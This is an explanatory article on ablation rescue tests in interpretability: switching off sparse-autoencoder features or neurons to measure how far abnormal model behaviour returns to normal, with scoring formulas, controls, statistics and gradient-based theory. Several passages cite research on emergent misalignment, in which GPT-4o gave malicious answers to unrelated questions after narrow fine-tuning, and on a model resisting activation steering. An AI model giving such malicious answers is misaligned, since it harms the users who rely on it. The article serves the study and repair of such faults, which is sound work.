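# Ablation Rescue Tests: Ranking Model Features as Intervention Targets, and Their Limits

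## Learned features and what it means to switch one off

An ablation rescue test is an experiment on an artificial neural network that is behaving abnormally. The experimenter switches off one learned feature, lets the computation continue, and measures how far normal behaviour returns. Repeating this for many features gives each a rescue score, which is used to rank the features as places to intervene. In a language model with an unwanted behaviour, a high-ranking feature is a candidate for repair. In a network that models a cell, a brain or a patient, the more ambitious hope is that the feature points to something a biologist or doctor could act on, but that conclusion requires a longer chain of inference.

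A feature here is a direction that a second network has learned to pick out in a space of numbers. Switching it off means making a small subtraction partway through a calculation.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. A series of layers transforms these lists, and the network uses the final result to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The network's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations are computed anew for each text.

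Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds to the list it receives instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running total the residual stream. At any point it is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another's, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately.

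Because the stream is a plain sum, an experimenter can subtract one contribution from it and leave the rest as it was. Whatever a layer adds also stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it, so an edit made just after layer 12 can affect layer 13 and later layers, but not earlier ones. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the individual numbers in the stream have no special standing, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same behaviour. There is therefore little reason to expect the 500th number, for example, to mean anything by itself. A direction, which is a particular mixture of all the numbers, is more likely to mean something.

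### Writing an activation as a sum of features

The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, but a network trained on much of the internet presumably has more things than that to represent. One explanation of how it does this is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines superposition by overlapping directions whose values a decoder can still read back. In its smallest example, two on-off features share a single number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A positive *h* means the first feature is on, and a negative *h* means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on at once and cancel, which happens once in ten thousand cases if each is independently on one time in a hundred. Sharing also causes interference, because a reading along one direction picks up a little of every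 other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this packing. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder takes an activation and returns a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, an activation *x* becomes

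$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, with length one, $f_i(x)$ is its strength on this input (zero or positive), and *b* is a constant. The last term, $\varepsilon(x)$, is the SAE error term, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training pushes the SAE to keep that error small while using few features at a time. The dictionary is much larger than the space it describes: for Pythia-70M, a small research model, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 features for every dimension. Nobody tells the SAE what to look for. Researchers look at the passages on which a feature is strong, or at the words it makes more likely, and name it afterwards.

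The error term may look like bookkeeping, but it matters a good deal for ablation. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms from the residual stream, they severely disrupted the model. Anyone who simply swapped an activation for its reconstruction, minus one feature, would therefore measure two kinds of damage at once. The usual remedy is to put the error back. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), the experimenters encode the activation, set the chosen strengths to zero, decode, and then add the original error. For a single feature nearly everything cancels, and what remains is

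$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,v_i$$

which is also the form of the ablation in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). One consequence is easy to miss. If the SAE captured only part of a concept, the rest sits in the error term (or in other features) and survives the ablation.

Researchers dispute whether SAE features are the right units. Marks and colleagues found that about 100 SAE nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's ability to match verbs to subjects, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. But Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons (the hidden units of the MLP layers) can be interpreted without a second network. They found that silencing the weakest 92.2% of the expert-neuron activations they tested in one large model raised its prediction loss by just 2.9%. In reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part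 1*, measured 23 open models and found that the number of neurons needed per token grows with model size, from about 14,000 to 286,000 across the Gemma 3 family.

An ablation test can switch off either a learned feature or a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as also adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so the subtraction has the same form for both.

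### Ablation, patching and steering

Zeroing a feature is one of several edits that differ only in the strength the experimenter puts in place of the original. If *c* is the new strength, then

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\,v_i$$

Suppose that an SAE has a feature for plural subjects, with strength 6 after "The teachers", 0 after "The teacher", and 3 on average over a balanced set of such sentences. (The numbers are invented; the sentence pair comes from Marks and colleagues, who track the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".)

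Zero-ablation sets *c* to 0. This removes the plural feature after "The teachers", which should weaken the preference for "are". It has no effect after "The teacher", where *c* is already 0.

Mean-ablation sets *c* to the average, here 3. The feature then has the same value in both sentences, so it no longer distinguishes singular from plural, but the network still receives a typical amount of it. Marks and colleagues compute the average separately for each position in the sentence. Using zero instead of the mean can change the measured effect, even for the same feature on the same input.

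Activation patching copies the value from another run. Putting the 6 from "The teachers" into the run on "The teacher" should push the network towards "are". Experimenters can also patch larger parts. The teaching note *Causal Interventions* uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Swapping the names in the prompt flips the answer. In this altered run, the experimenter then overwrites the output of one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) with its value from the original run. If the preference for "Mary" comes back, that head was carrying information the answer depends on. Copying from the altered run into the original is a different experiment and may give a different result.

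Steering sets *c* to any value the experimenter chooses, or adds a multiple of $v_i$ to the stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered neurons on questions that require the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for the step from city to state, and steering them changed the model's answer.

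Ablation and steering can give different results for the same feature, and the formula shows one reason. Zero-ablation depends on both the feature's direction and the strength the encoder computes, while adding a multiple of $v_i$ depends only on the direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that an SAE can learn a geometrically correct direction while its encoder never detects the feature when it is present. Ablating such a feature has no effect, though steering along its direction may have a large one. Steering also has no built-in limit on its size, whereas zero-ablation can subtract only the strength the encoder computes.

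An experimenter who switches off a feature has to choose where in the text to do it and what to compare the result with. The ablations in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* apply only at the final position of the prompt, while zero-ablation in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) covers every position after the first. A comparison is needed because removing almost anything from a network may do some harm. In one task from *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, where the model had to work out a rule from examples in its prompt, ablating nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating sets of nine other features, matched for how often and how strongly they fire, left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

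### Necessity and sufficiency

A feature can be active in every abnormal run and still play no part in the abnormal behaviour. Shi and colleagues allow for this by sorting claims about features into six levels. The lowest is that some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations. The fifth is that the network uses the feature, which ablation and steering support. Only an account that correctly predicts the results of new interventions reaches the sixth. They also cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, which is a reason to be cautious about the lower levels.

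Within the fifth level, necessity and sufficiency are separate claims. A feature is necessary for a behaviour if removing it removes the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour. A stricter test of sufficiency keeps the chosen units and removes everything else of the same kind.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) has a clear case of both, with a group of six neurons in the model Llama-3.1-8B that bear on the article "an". The researchers measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they part. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 on prompts involving "an", a very large change. Then they kept those six, together with four neurons that are always on, and removed all the other MLP neurons in the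 same six layers. The median divergence was 0.053. So the six were necessary for the prediction and, with a little constant support, close to sufficient as far as those layers go. (The attention layers, and the MLP layers elsewhere, were still running.)

A feature is often necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, but not both. A feature that marks the end of a relative clause might be necessary for choosing the right verb in "The girls that the teacher sees have", but adding it to another sentence would not indicate whether the subject is singular or plural. If two features are each sufficient to produce "are", the network still produces it when only one of them is removed.

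An ablation rescue test checks whether a feature is necessary for an abnormal behaviour. If a model gives a wrong answer and setting a feature to zero restores the right one, then the wrong answer depended on that feature in that run. To test whether the feature is sufficient to cause the wrong answer, the experimenter has to turn it up in a normal run.

### Where the word "rescue" comes from

Geneticists learn what a gene does partly by deleting it and watching what goes wrong. But a mouse without a gene differs from a normal mouse in other ways too. *Applications of Transgenic and Knockout Mice in Alcohol Research* lists adaptations during development and the effects of the animal's other genes, either of which can change behaviour that the missing gene does not directly control. To check that the missing gene is responsible, geneticists insert a normal copy into the mutant. If the animal's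 observable traits (its phenotype) return to normal, they call the mutation "rescued" and have much stronger evidence that losing the gene caused the change. *Modelling human genetic disorders in Xenopus tropicalis*, a review of methods for studying human disease in frogs, describes this test as the "ultimate control".

A rescue can be inexact. In *BmS6K Regulates Growth and Survival Traits of Silkworm, Bombyx mori*, the researchers deleted a growth gene from silkworms, which then grew slowly and often died. When the researchers put the gene back in a separate line, the larvae were still lighter than normal for the first four days of the fifth larval stage. They caught up by the fifth day, and their pupae were heavier than normal.

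In genetics, a rescue experiment restores a missing part. The version for neural networks uses the same word for removing a part by ablation. Patching a value from a normal run into an abnormal one is closer to the original meaning. Genetics also has a form of rescue by removal, called synthetic rescue, in which a second mutation makes up for the harm done by a first. *Experimental evolution of diverse Escherichia coli metabolic mutants identifies genetic loci* gives a simple example. Bacteria that feed on the sugar acid gluconate and lack the gene *eda* build up a toxic intermediate and grow badly. Deleting another gene, *edd*, stops the cell from making the intermediate, and growth recovers.

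The defect was the loss of *eda*. The *edd* gene worked normally, and deleting it helped because that cut off the supply of the poison. A feature with a high rescue score may likewise be a good place to intervene without being where the fault began. A removal that helps in one setting may also fail to help in another. *Synthetic rescue in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (Choi and Chung, 2026) describes a yeast gene, *SGS1*, whose deletion almost fully cures the slow growth of cells with a defective *TOP3* gene. But in cells with a particular mutation in the gene *DNA2*, losing *SGS1* makes the genome severely unstable.

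Choi and Chung also distinguish complete rescue, which brings growth close to normal, from partial rescue, which improves growth but does not bring it close to normal. A feature's rescue score measures rescue on a continuous scale, as the share of the gap between abnormal and normal behaviour that ablating the feature closes.

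## How an ablation rescue test scores and ranks features

The name "ablation rescue" is not standard. Many papers run this test or a similar one under another name, and a few use "rescue" for a different edit. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for comparing SAEs, includes a similar test called spurious correlation removal. It starts with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, trained on data in which, for example, every doctor is a man. The probe learns gender along with profession, so it does badly on balanced data. Zeroing a few gender features restores some of the lost accuracy, and the score is the fraction restored. This is the rescue formula applied to a probe. Karvonen and colleagues compute the score from stored activations without running the rest of the language model, so a high score doesn't show whether the model's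 own behaviour would recover.

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) uses the same ratio for activation patching and calls it the "normalised restoration score". In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) count how often an edit turns a wrong answer into a correct one. In *Med-SegLens* (2026), "failure recovery" mostly means amplifying features in networks that had outlined tumours badly on medical scans. The "rescue" in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) puts something back, as a rescue in genetics does. After corrupting a robot controller's instructions, the experimenters gave it a correct chain of reasoning, which recovered more than half of an 85.8-point loss in success rate.

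### The procedure

Under any of these names, a full test that ends in a ranking has five steps:

1. Define a number *b* that measures how abnormal the behaviour is.
2. Collect abnormal runs and matched normal runs.
3. Choose candidate features using one part of the data.
4. In abnormal runs from another part, ablate each candidate separately and measure *b* again.
5. Score each candidate by how much of the gap it closes, and sort the list.

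The measure *b* can be a rate, such as the share of answers that a judge marks as malicious, or a finer-grained quantity. For multiple-choice questions, Nourbakhsh and colleagues used the logit of the correct letter (the raw score that the network converts into a probability) minus the highest logit among the wrong letters. This margin can change a lot without changing the answer, which helps in detecting small effects but makes it easy to mistake them for repairs.

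Matched runs differ as little as possible. If they also differ in length or topic, features for length and topic will turn up among the candidates. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied the small language model GPT-2 on pairs of John-and-Mary sentences that differ only in the names. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used the same 44 prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after training it further on bad advice in a single field, such as car maintenance. After that training, the model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

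A large dictionary has too many features to ablate one by one, so researchers have to shortlist some first. Wang and colleagues started with 2.1 million features and kept the 1,000 whose average activation had risen most after the extra training. They steered with each of those and ended with ten that strongly controlled the malicious behaviour. However, a shortlist based on rising activation leaves out any feature that normally prevents the behaviour and has become less active.

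Nourbakhsh and colleagues started with features that helped predict wrong answers, then screened out those that mostly tracked the answer letter, the wording of the prompt, the order of the options, or the text and its topic. Of the features chosen by an earlier method, HalluSAE, 95.5% failed the same screening. The HalluSAE features moved the margin further than the features Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose, but did not significantly improve the rate at which wrong answers became right.

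The features on even a well-screened shortlist are only correlates. Munigety trained an SAE on GPT-2's activations and found features that fired strongly for one name and hardly at all for others. Among fifteen of these features, the more selective ones tended to have less causal effect (a correlation of −0.56). The ablation step can therefore easily reorder the shortlist.

The data have to be split because a feature that stands out among thousands on one set of examples does so partly by luck. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used about 60% of their questions for discovery, 20% for validation and 20% for the interventions. With few examples, one can choose features on one half, test them on the other, and then swap the halves. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, did this with 100 requests to Llama-3.3-70B, such as a request to draft a message with an unkind premise. The model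 sometimes "derailed", meaning that it asked a clarifying question instead of answering. The target was a single direction in the residual stream (the average activation before a derail minus the average before other responses) rather than an SAE feature, but the same logic applies. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical, so neither was an accident of the items in its half.

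Choosing between zero-ablation and mean-ablation before looking at any scores is also wise, because the choice can change which component ranks first. The LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports this effect for attention heads.

### The rescue score

For feature *i*, the score is

$$R_i = \frac{b_{\text{abnormal}} - b_{\text{ablated},\,i}}{b_{\text{abnormal}} - b_{\text{normal}}}$$

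A feature's score is the share of the gap that ablating it closes. A score of 0 means the ablation changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the behaviour.

A negative score means that the ablation made things worse, perhaps because the feature was suppressing the faulty behaviour. A score above 1 means that the ablation overcorrected. If the fault is that a model agrees with its users too often, ablating a feature that scores 1.5 makes the model disagree more than a normal model does. This is a new fault, but ranking features from highest score to lowest would place that feature above one that restored normal behaviour exactly. Both kinds of score occur in practice. When Munigety patched single attention heads from a normal run into an altered one, one head in layer 9 scored 1.02 by the same kind of ratio, and a head in layer 10 scored well below zero.

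For yes-or-no behaviours, *b* is a rate. In the first half of Jalal-Kamali's experiment, ablating the direction reduced the number of derails from 21 to 9 out of 50, and in the other half from 23 to 5. If zero derails is taken as normal, the scores are 0.57 and 0.78. The reductions are net figures. In the first half, 14 requests stopped derailing and 2 started.

Multiplying *b* by a constant, even a negative one, leaves the score unchanged because the constant cancels in the ratio. A nonlinear change of scale, such as from probability to log-odds, can change the score. Suppose that a wrong answer has a probability of 98% in the abnormal run and 2% in the normal run, and that an ablation lowers it from 98% to 88%. *R* is then 0.10 measured in probability, but 0.24 measured in log-odds, which behave like logits. An ablation can even improve one measure while worsening another. In *Size-Matched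 Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) removed blocks from an image classifier one at a time and found one whose removal lowered accuracy but raised the average probability of the right class.

The ratio also becomes unstable when the gap is small, because dividing by a number near zero turns noise into large scores. Averaging the numerator and denominator separately over all runs and then dividing is safer than averaging the ratios of single runs.

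### A worked example

Imagine a network with four features, E, P, Q and S, whose behaviour is

$$b = \max(P, Q) - S, \quad \text{or } 0 \text{ if that is negative.}$$

Either P or Q can drive the behaviour, and S suppresses it. E does not appear in the formula, so it only correlates with the behaviour. In the abnormal run, E = 1, P = 1, Q = 0.8 and S = 0, which gives *b* = 1. In the normal run, all four features and *b* are 0. In the abnormal run, E fires at step 1, P and Q fire at step 3, and the behaviour occurs at step 4.

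| Ablated | Strength in the abnormal run | First active | *b* after ablation | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | step 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P | 1 | step 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.8 | step 3 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 0 | never | 1 | 0 |
| P and Q together | 1 and 0.8 | step 3 | 0 | 1 |

P ranks first with a score of 0.2, and every other feature scores zero. Removing P has little effect because Q takes over at 0.8, and removing Q has no effect because P was already the larger of the two. Removing both eliminates the behaviour. Because the two features are redundant, a test that removes one feature at a time underrates both.

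S scores zero for a different reason. It is a protective feature that has become inactive, so ablating it has no effect. Setting S to 1 gives *b* = 0, a complete repair, but that is steering, which the test does not include.

We can also rank the same features by controllability and temporal lead. Controllability is how far one can move the behaviour by setting a feature to different values. If the strengths may range from 0 to 1, then in the abnormal run changing S can move *b* all the way from 1 to 0, changing P can move it only between 0.8 and 1, and changing E or Q cannot move it at all. S therefore ranks first. Temporal lead is how long before the behaviour a feature departs from normal. E leads by three steps and P and Q by one, so E ranks first.

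The three criteria each select a different feature, and each measures its own quantity correctly. E would make a good alarm, but intervening on it would not help. P is a cause, but choosing it as the intervention target because of its rank would close only a fifth of the gap, while intervening on S, or on P and Q together, could close all of it.

Mean-ablation changes some of these numbers. With one abnormal and one normal run, the averages of P and Q are 0.5 and 0.4. Setting P to its average still gives a score of 0.2, because Q is still 0.8. Setting both to their averages leaves *b* at 0.5, so the pair's score drops from 1 to 0.5. It drops only because the averages include the abnormal run.

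### Rescue and ordinary importance

Most published ablation results measure how far a working network's performance falls when a part is removed, so they are not rescues. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares ways of ranking features in robot controllers by zeroing each top feature separately and recording the drop in the robot's success rate. The LessWrong post on zero- and mean-ablation ranks features by how strongly they respond to repeated text. Removing the top 5 lowered a language model's accuracy at copying tokens by 2.6 percentage points, and removing the top 50 lowered it by 10.1, while removing 50 random features lowered it by less than one point.

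SAEBench contains both kinds of test. Spurious correlation removal measures how much accuracy a biased probe regains. Targeted probe perturbation measures how much accuracy a probe loses when the features for its own class are removed, compared with how much probes for other classes lose.

A feature's ordinary importance can differ completely from its rescue score. In the worked example, all four features are inactive in the normal run, so ablating them there changes nothing and their ordinary importance is zero, yet P has a rescue score of 0.2. Conversely, a feature that the network needs for basic grammar would have high ordinary importance, but removing it would do too much damage to be a useful repair. Ordinary importance is still worth measuring alongside rescue, as an estimate of how much a repair would harm the model's normal behavior.

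### Controls

In a real network, an ablation can lower *b* for reasons that have little to do with what the feature represents. Each of the usual controls addresses one of these reasons.

Random features are the simplest comparison. They need to be about as active as the candidates, because most features in a large dictionary are silent on any given text. Ablating a silent feature does nothing, so almost any candidate would look good beside it. Nourbakhsh and colleagues drew five random features that were active in each setting. For each one, they picked up to ten questions on which it fired most strongly and made the same edits as for the selected features. The selected features turned more wrong answers into right ones when the edit covered the question or the answer options. But such flips were rare, and the direction of a feature's effect was not stable when the researchers reworded the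 prompt or reordered the options, so a candidate that beats random features can still be a poor place to intervene.

#### Edits of matched size

Two equally active features can change the residual stream by different amounts when removed. Ablating one SAE feature subtracts a vector whose length matches the feature's strength, so a fair control subtracts a random vector of the same length at the same place. For a set of features, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) builds a control set by adding other features in random order until removing them would subtract a vector of nearly the same length as removing the original set would.

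Kousar and Zia show how much this control can matter. In a network called MambaVision, they replaced each block's output with its average, then repeated the edit with its numbers shuffled. The shuffled edit had the same size and location but no longer matched what the block had computed. In the smallest version of the model, block L2B4 looked the most important because replacing its output lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points. But the shuffled edits lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average. L2B4 had ranked first because it received the largest edit, at a place where the network is sensitive to changes.

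This is not true of every network. In DeiT-Small, an image model without MambaVision's special blocks, the real and shuffled edits differed significantly in seven of twelve layers. The control can also be too harsh. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled edits caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real edit a drop of 1.4, probably because shuffling moves large values into coordinates that are normally small. Kousar and Zia therefore also ran a gentler control, which keeps every value in place but flips the sign of about half of them. A single shuffle is also not enough. In another model, Swin-T, one block's measured effect exceeded its control's by 1.65 points with a single shuffle, but by only 0.32 when they averaged over ten.

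These all measure damage, and there are many ways to damage a network. Random edits seem much less likely to repair one. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports that, in 72 failed runs of a language model, moving an activation halfway towards its value in a matching clean run corrected 51.4% of the failures. Random edits of the same length corrected 2.78%, and random edits at right angles to the clean direction corrected 1.56%. Jalal-Kamali likewise found that removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 out of 50 responses in the first half, but only reduced the number of derails from 21 to 19. A high rescue score is therefore harder to get by accident than a high importance score, at least where normal behaviour means doing something specific and correct.

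#### Harm to everything else

When normal behaviour only means *not* doing something, a rescue can easily happen by accident. If *b* is the share of answers that are malicious, a model that produces gibberish has *b* = 0 and a perfect rescue score. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by limiting steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the same limit.

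The more general check is to make the same edit in normal runs and on unrelated tasks. Karvonen and colleagues use SAE features to remove a model's knowledge of hazardous biology, then test the model on other subjects from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. To measure how selective an edit is, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* divides the change in the intended feature by the average change in all the others. Indiscriminate damage should give a ratio near 1.

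McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used this check in an ordinary test of feature importance. When they steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic, it occasionally stopped, wrote a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and started again. Zeroing 26 features reduced the share of responses that restarted from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random features did not. The model's first attempts scored 26.3 out of 100 before the ablation and 27.4 after it, so the drop in restarts was not a side effect of generally worse answers.

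#### Testing many features at once

About 50 of 1,000 useless features should look significant when tested at the usual 5% level. Kousar and Zia used the Holm procedure to correct for this. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. In the smallest MambaVision, five of the twelve blocks appeared to differ from their shuffled controls when tested individually, but only one did after the correction.

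With 1,000 candidates, the smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.00005. If an experimenter computes *p*-values by counting how many random edits do as well as the real one, they would need about 20,000 random edits per feature to reach that threshold. This is a practical reason to keep the shortlist small.

Correction does not fix the scores themselves. The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, because features reach the top partly by chance. The top features therefore need to be measured again on fresh runs. McKenzie and colleagues tested their 26 features on held-out prompts, where ablating them reduced successful self-correction by 30–45%.

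Repeating the test with new random seeds helps show how reliable the ranking is. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) did this for spurious correlation removal. With ten features removed, one SAE scored 0.174 on average, and two single scores had to differ by at least 0.031 for the difference to be reliable. With 500 removed, the average was 0.351 and the required difference was 0.086. When Chanin trained four similar kinds of SAE from three random seeds each, a different kind ranked first for each seed. These margins apply to scores for whole SAEs, not single features, so feature scores need their own repeats. Two features whose scores differ by less than the spread between repeats should share a rank.

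## What an ablation score measures, in theory

Repeats and controls can show that a rescue score is reliable, but they don't explain why removing a feature that closely tracks a behaviour so often has little effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* offers an explanation. Researchers discover features by observation, running ordinary prompts and looking for features whose strengths rise and fall with the behaviour. They then intervene on those features, which can put the network into states that the prompts never produced.

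A small example shows how much observation can leave open. Suppose that we have seen a network's output *F* on only two prompts, with activations $x_1$ and $x_2$, and want to know what happens if we push the activation along a direction *v* at right angles to the difference between them. Now consider a family of other networks with outputs

$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\,v\cdot(x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero at both $x_1$ and $x_2$, so all these networks give the same outputs on both prompts. Any correlation or statistical test therefore gives the same result for all of them. But a push of length one along *v* changes the output by an extra *t*, and *t* can be any number. The same construction works with more prompts, as long as the average push is not a combination of the differences between observed activations. In the paper's experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members,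 so their differences covered at most ten dimensions out of thousands. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those ten dimensions.

This limit applies only to someone who has nothing but observations. Anyone with the network's weights can compute the missing information, the gradient, with one backward pass per prompt.

### Why the effect has two parts

The gradient tells us how fast the output would change if we added a little of a feature's direction. Call this slope *s*, and call the feature's strength *f*. Zero-ablation subtracts *f* units, so if the slope stays roughly constant along the way, the output changes by −*fs*. This is the first-order effect of the ablation. Its average over many runs is

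$$-E[fs] = -E[f]\,E[s] - \operatorname{cov}(f, s)$$

because a covariance is, by definition, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. The mean-activation term, −*E*[*f*]*E*[*s*], is what we would predict from the feature's average strength and the network's average sensitivity to it. The covariance term corrects for the fact that strength and sensitivity may vary together, and it can have either sign. For a feature that fires at several positions in the text, we add up both terms over the positions.

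Suppose (with invented numbers) that a feature has strength 8 in one run out of four and 0 in the rest. The slope is −0.5 in the run where it fires and +0.5 in the other three. The average strength is 2 and the average slope is 0.25, so by the mean-activation term alone, ablation would lower the output by 0.5. In fact, ablation raises the output by 4 in the run where the feature fires and changes nothing in the other three, so the output rises by 1 on average. The covariance term accounts for the difference of 1.5 between the two averages.

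Sparse features are especially prone to this. For a feature that acts at one position, the ratio of the covariance term to the mean-activation term equals the correlation between *f* and *s* multiplied by the coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of each. A feature that fires at constant strength in 1% of runs has a coefficient of variation of about 10, so even a modest correlation can make the covariance term the larger of the two.

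To first order, the numerator of the rescue score is the average of *fs* over the abnormal runs, where *s* is now the slope of the abnormality measure *b*. Using slopes from normal runs, where the feature may be inactive, can therefore give a predicted rescue of the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

Many discovery methods examine only the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so they can miss the effects of ablating a feature at earlier positions. A linear probe at the last position predicts the effect of an ablation by multiplying its coefficient by the average change in its input score. Suppose a feature is active on "Turkey" but inactive by the end of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating it does not change the last position at that layer, so the probe predicts no effect. But later attention layers may carry information from "Turkey" to the end of the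 sentence, and the ablation may change that information a great deal.

### How well gradients predict real ablations

The researchers tested these ideas on four language models and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and doing simple arithmetic. They used FDFI, an observational method that scores importance while allowing for dependence between features, to choose features. They then ablated the features one at a time on separate prompts and recorded the log-probability of the answer.

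| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-task pairs | 46 | 230 | 457 | 23 |
| Covariance term larger than mean-activation term | 52% | 34% | 39% | 17% |
| Covariance term reverses the predicted sign | 26% | 17% | 18% | 4% |
| Probe predicts almost no effect, gradient predicts one | 37% | 30% | 29% | 4% |
| Gradient gets the sign of the real effect right | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
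| Probe gets the sign of the real effect right | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |

The probe does worse than chance because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and a last-position probe predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive at that position. The gradient predicted the signs of effects better than their sizes. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.94 or above within tasks on GPT-2 and Llama, but at only about 0.6 on the two Gemma models.

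Estimates of the covariance term warrant some caution. After correction for multiple testing, the term differed significantly from zero for 24 of 46 estimates on GPT-2, but for only 27 of 227 on Gemma-2-2B and 58 of 447 on Gemma-2-9B. Its size relative to the other term also depends on which features are chosen. Among Gemma features that fire regularly at the last position and have large probe coefficients, the covariance term was the larger of the two in only 3–4% of cases.

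The researchers also used gradients to pick sets of up to ten features per task, then ablated each set on held-out prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, these sets had larger effects than sets picked by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficients. They had larger effects than the FDFI sets in 23 of the 28, but that advantage varied too much across tasks to rule out chance.

An observational ranking can place a feature with little effect on the output above one with a larger effect. For example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the feature that FDFI ranked first of 39 subtracted a vector of length 97 in total and raised the probability only to 0.353. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature subtracted a vector of length 24 and raised it to 0.403. The gradient had predicted both changes closely. If the goal were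 to correct the model's low confidence in "Turkish", the 23rd-ranked feature would be the better place to intervene. On a similar prompt about Lebanon, zeroing the same feature raised the probability of "Arabic" only from 0.448 to 0.462. The researchers selected the Turkish example afterwards, by a rule that required the gradient-based set to do better, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

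### Disturbance and progress

An ablation changes the probabilities of many tokens besides the answer. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, predicts the total change from Fisher information, which measures how quickly a probability distribution changes as one varies the numbers that produce it. For a small edit δ to the activation, the KL divergence between the old and new next-token distributions is approximately

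$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} G\,\delta$$

where the matrix *G* records how sensitive the next-token distribution is to each direction at that layer. Ablating a feature of strength *f* and direction *v* gives δ = −*fv*, so the predicted cost is ½*f*² times $v^{\top}Gv$. A strong feature costs little to remove if its direction hardly affects the output.

Picozzi tested this with 303 ablations of SAE features in Pythia-410M, computing each Fisher prediction before running the ablation. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL divergence, compared with 0.896 for the feature's activation size. Activation size is a decent guide to how much an ablation will disturb the model, and the Fisher prediction is nearly perfect, at least for this one SAE at one layer.

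But disturbance has no direction. The formula gives the same cost for δ and −δ, so adding a certain amount of a feature disturbs the output about as much as subtracting it, although one may repair the behaviour and the other make it worse. Even two edits that both weaken a wrong answer can differ. Suppose that a model gives 80% to a wrong answer, 10% to the right one and 10% to an irrelevant word. One ablation moves 40 percentage points from the wrong answer to the right one, and another moves the same amount to the irrelevant word. Both have a KL divergence of 0.39, but only the former makes the right answer the most likely. (If *b* were simply the probability of the wrong answer, both would also get the same rescue score, which is a good reason to include the right answer in *b*.)

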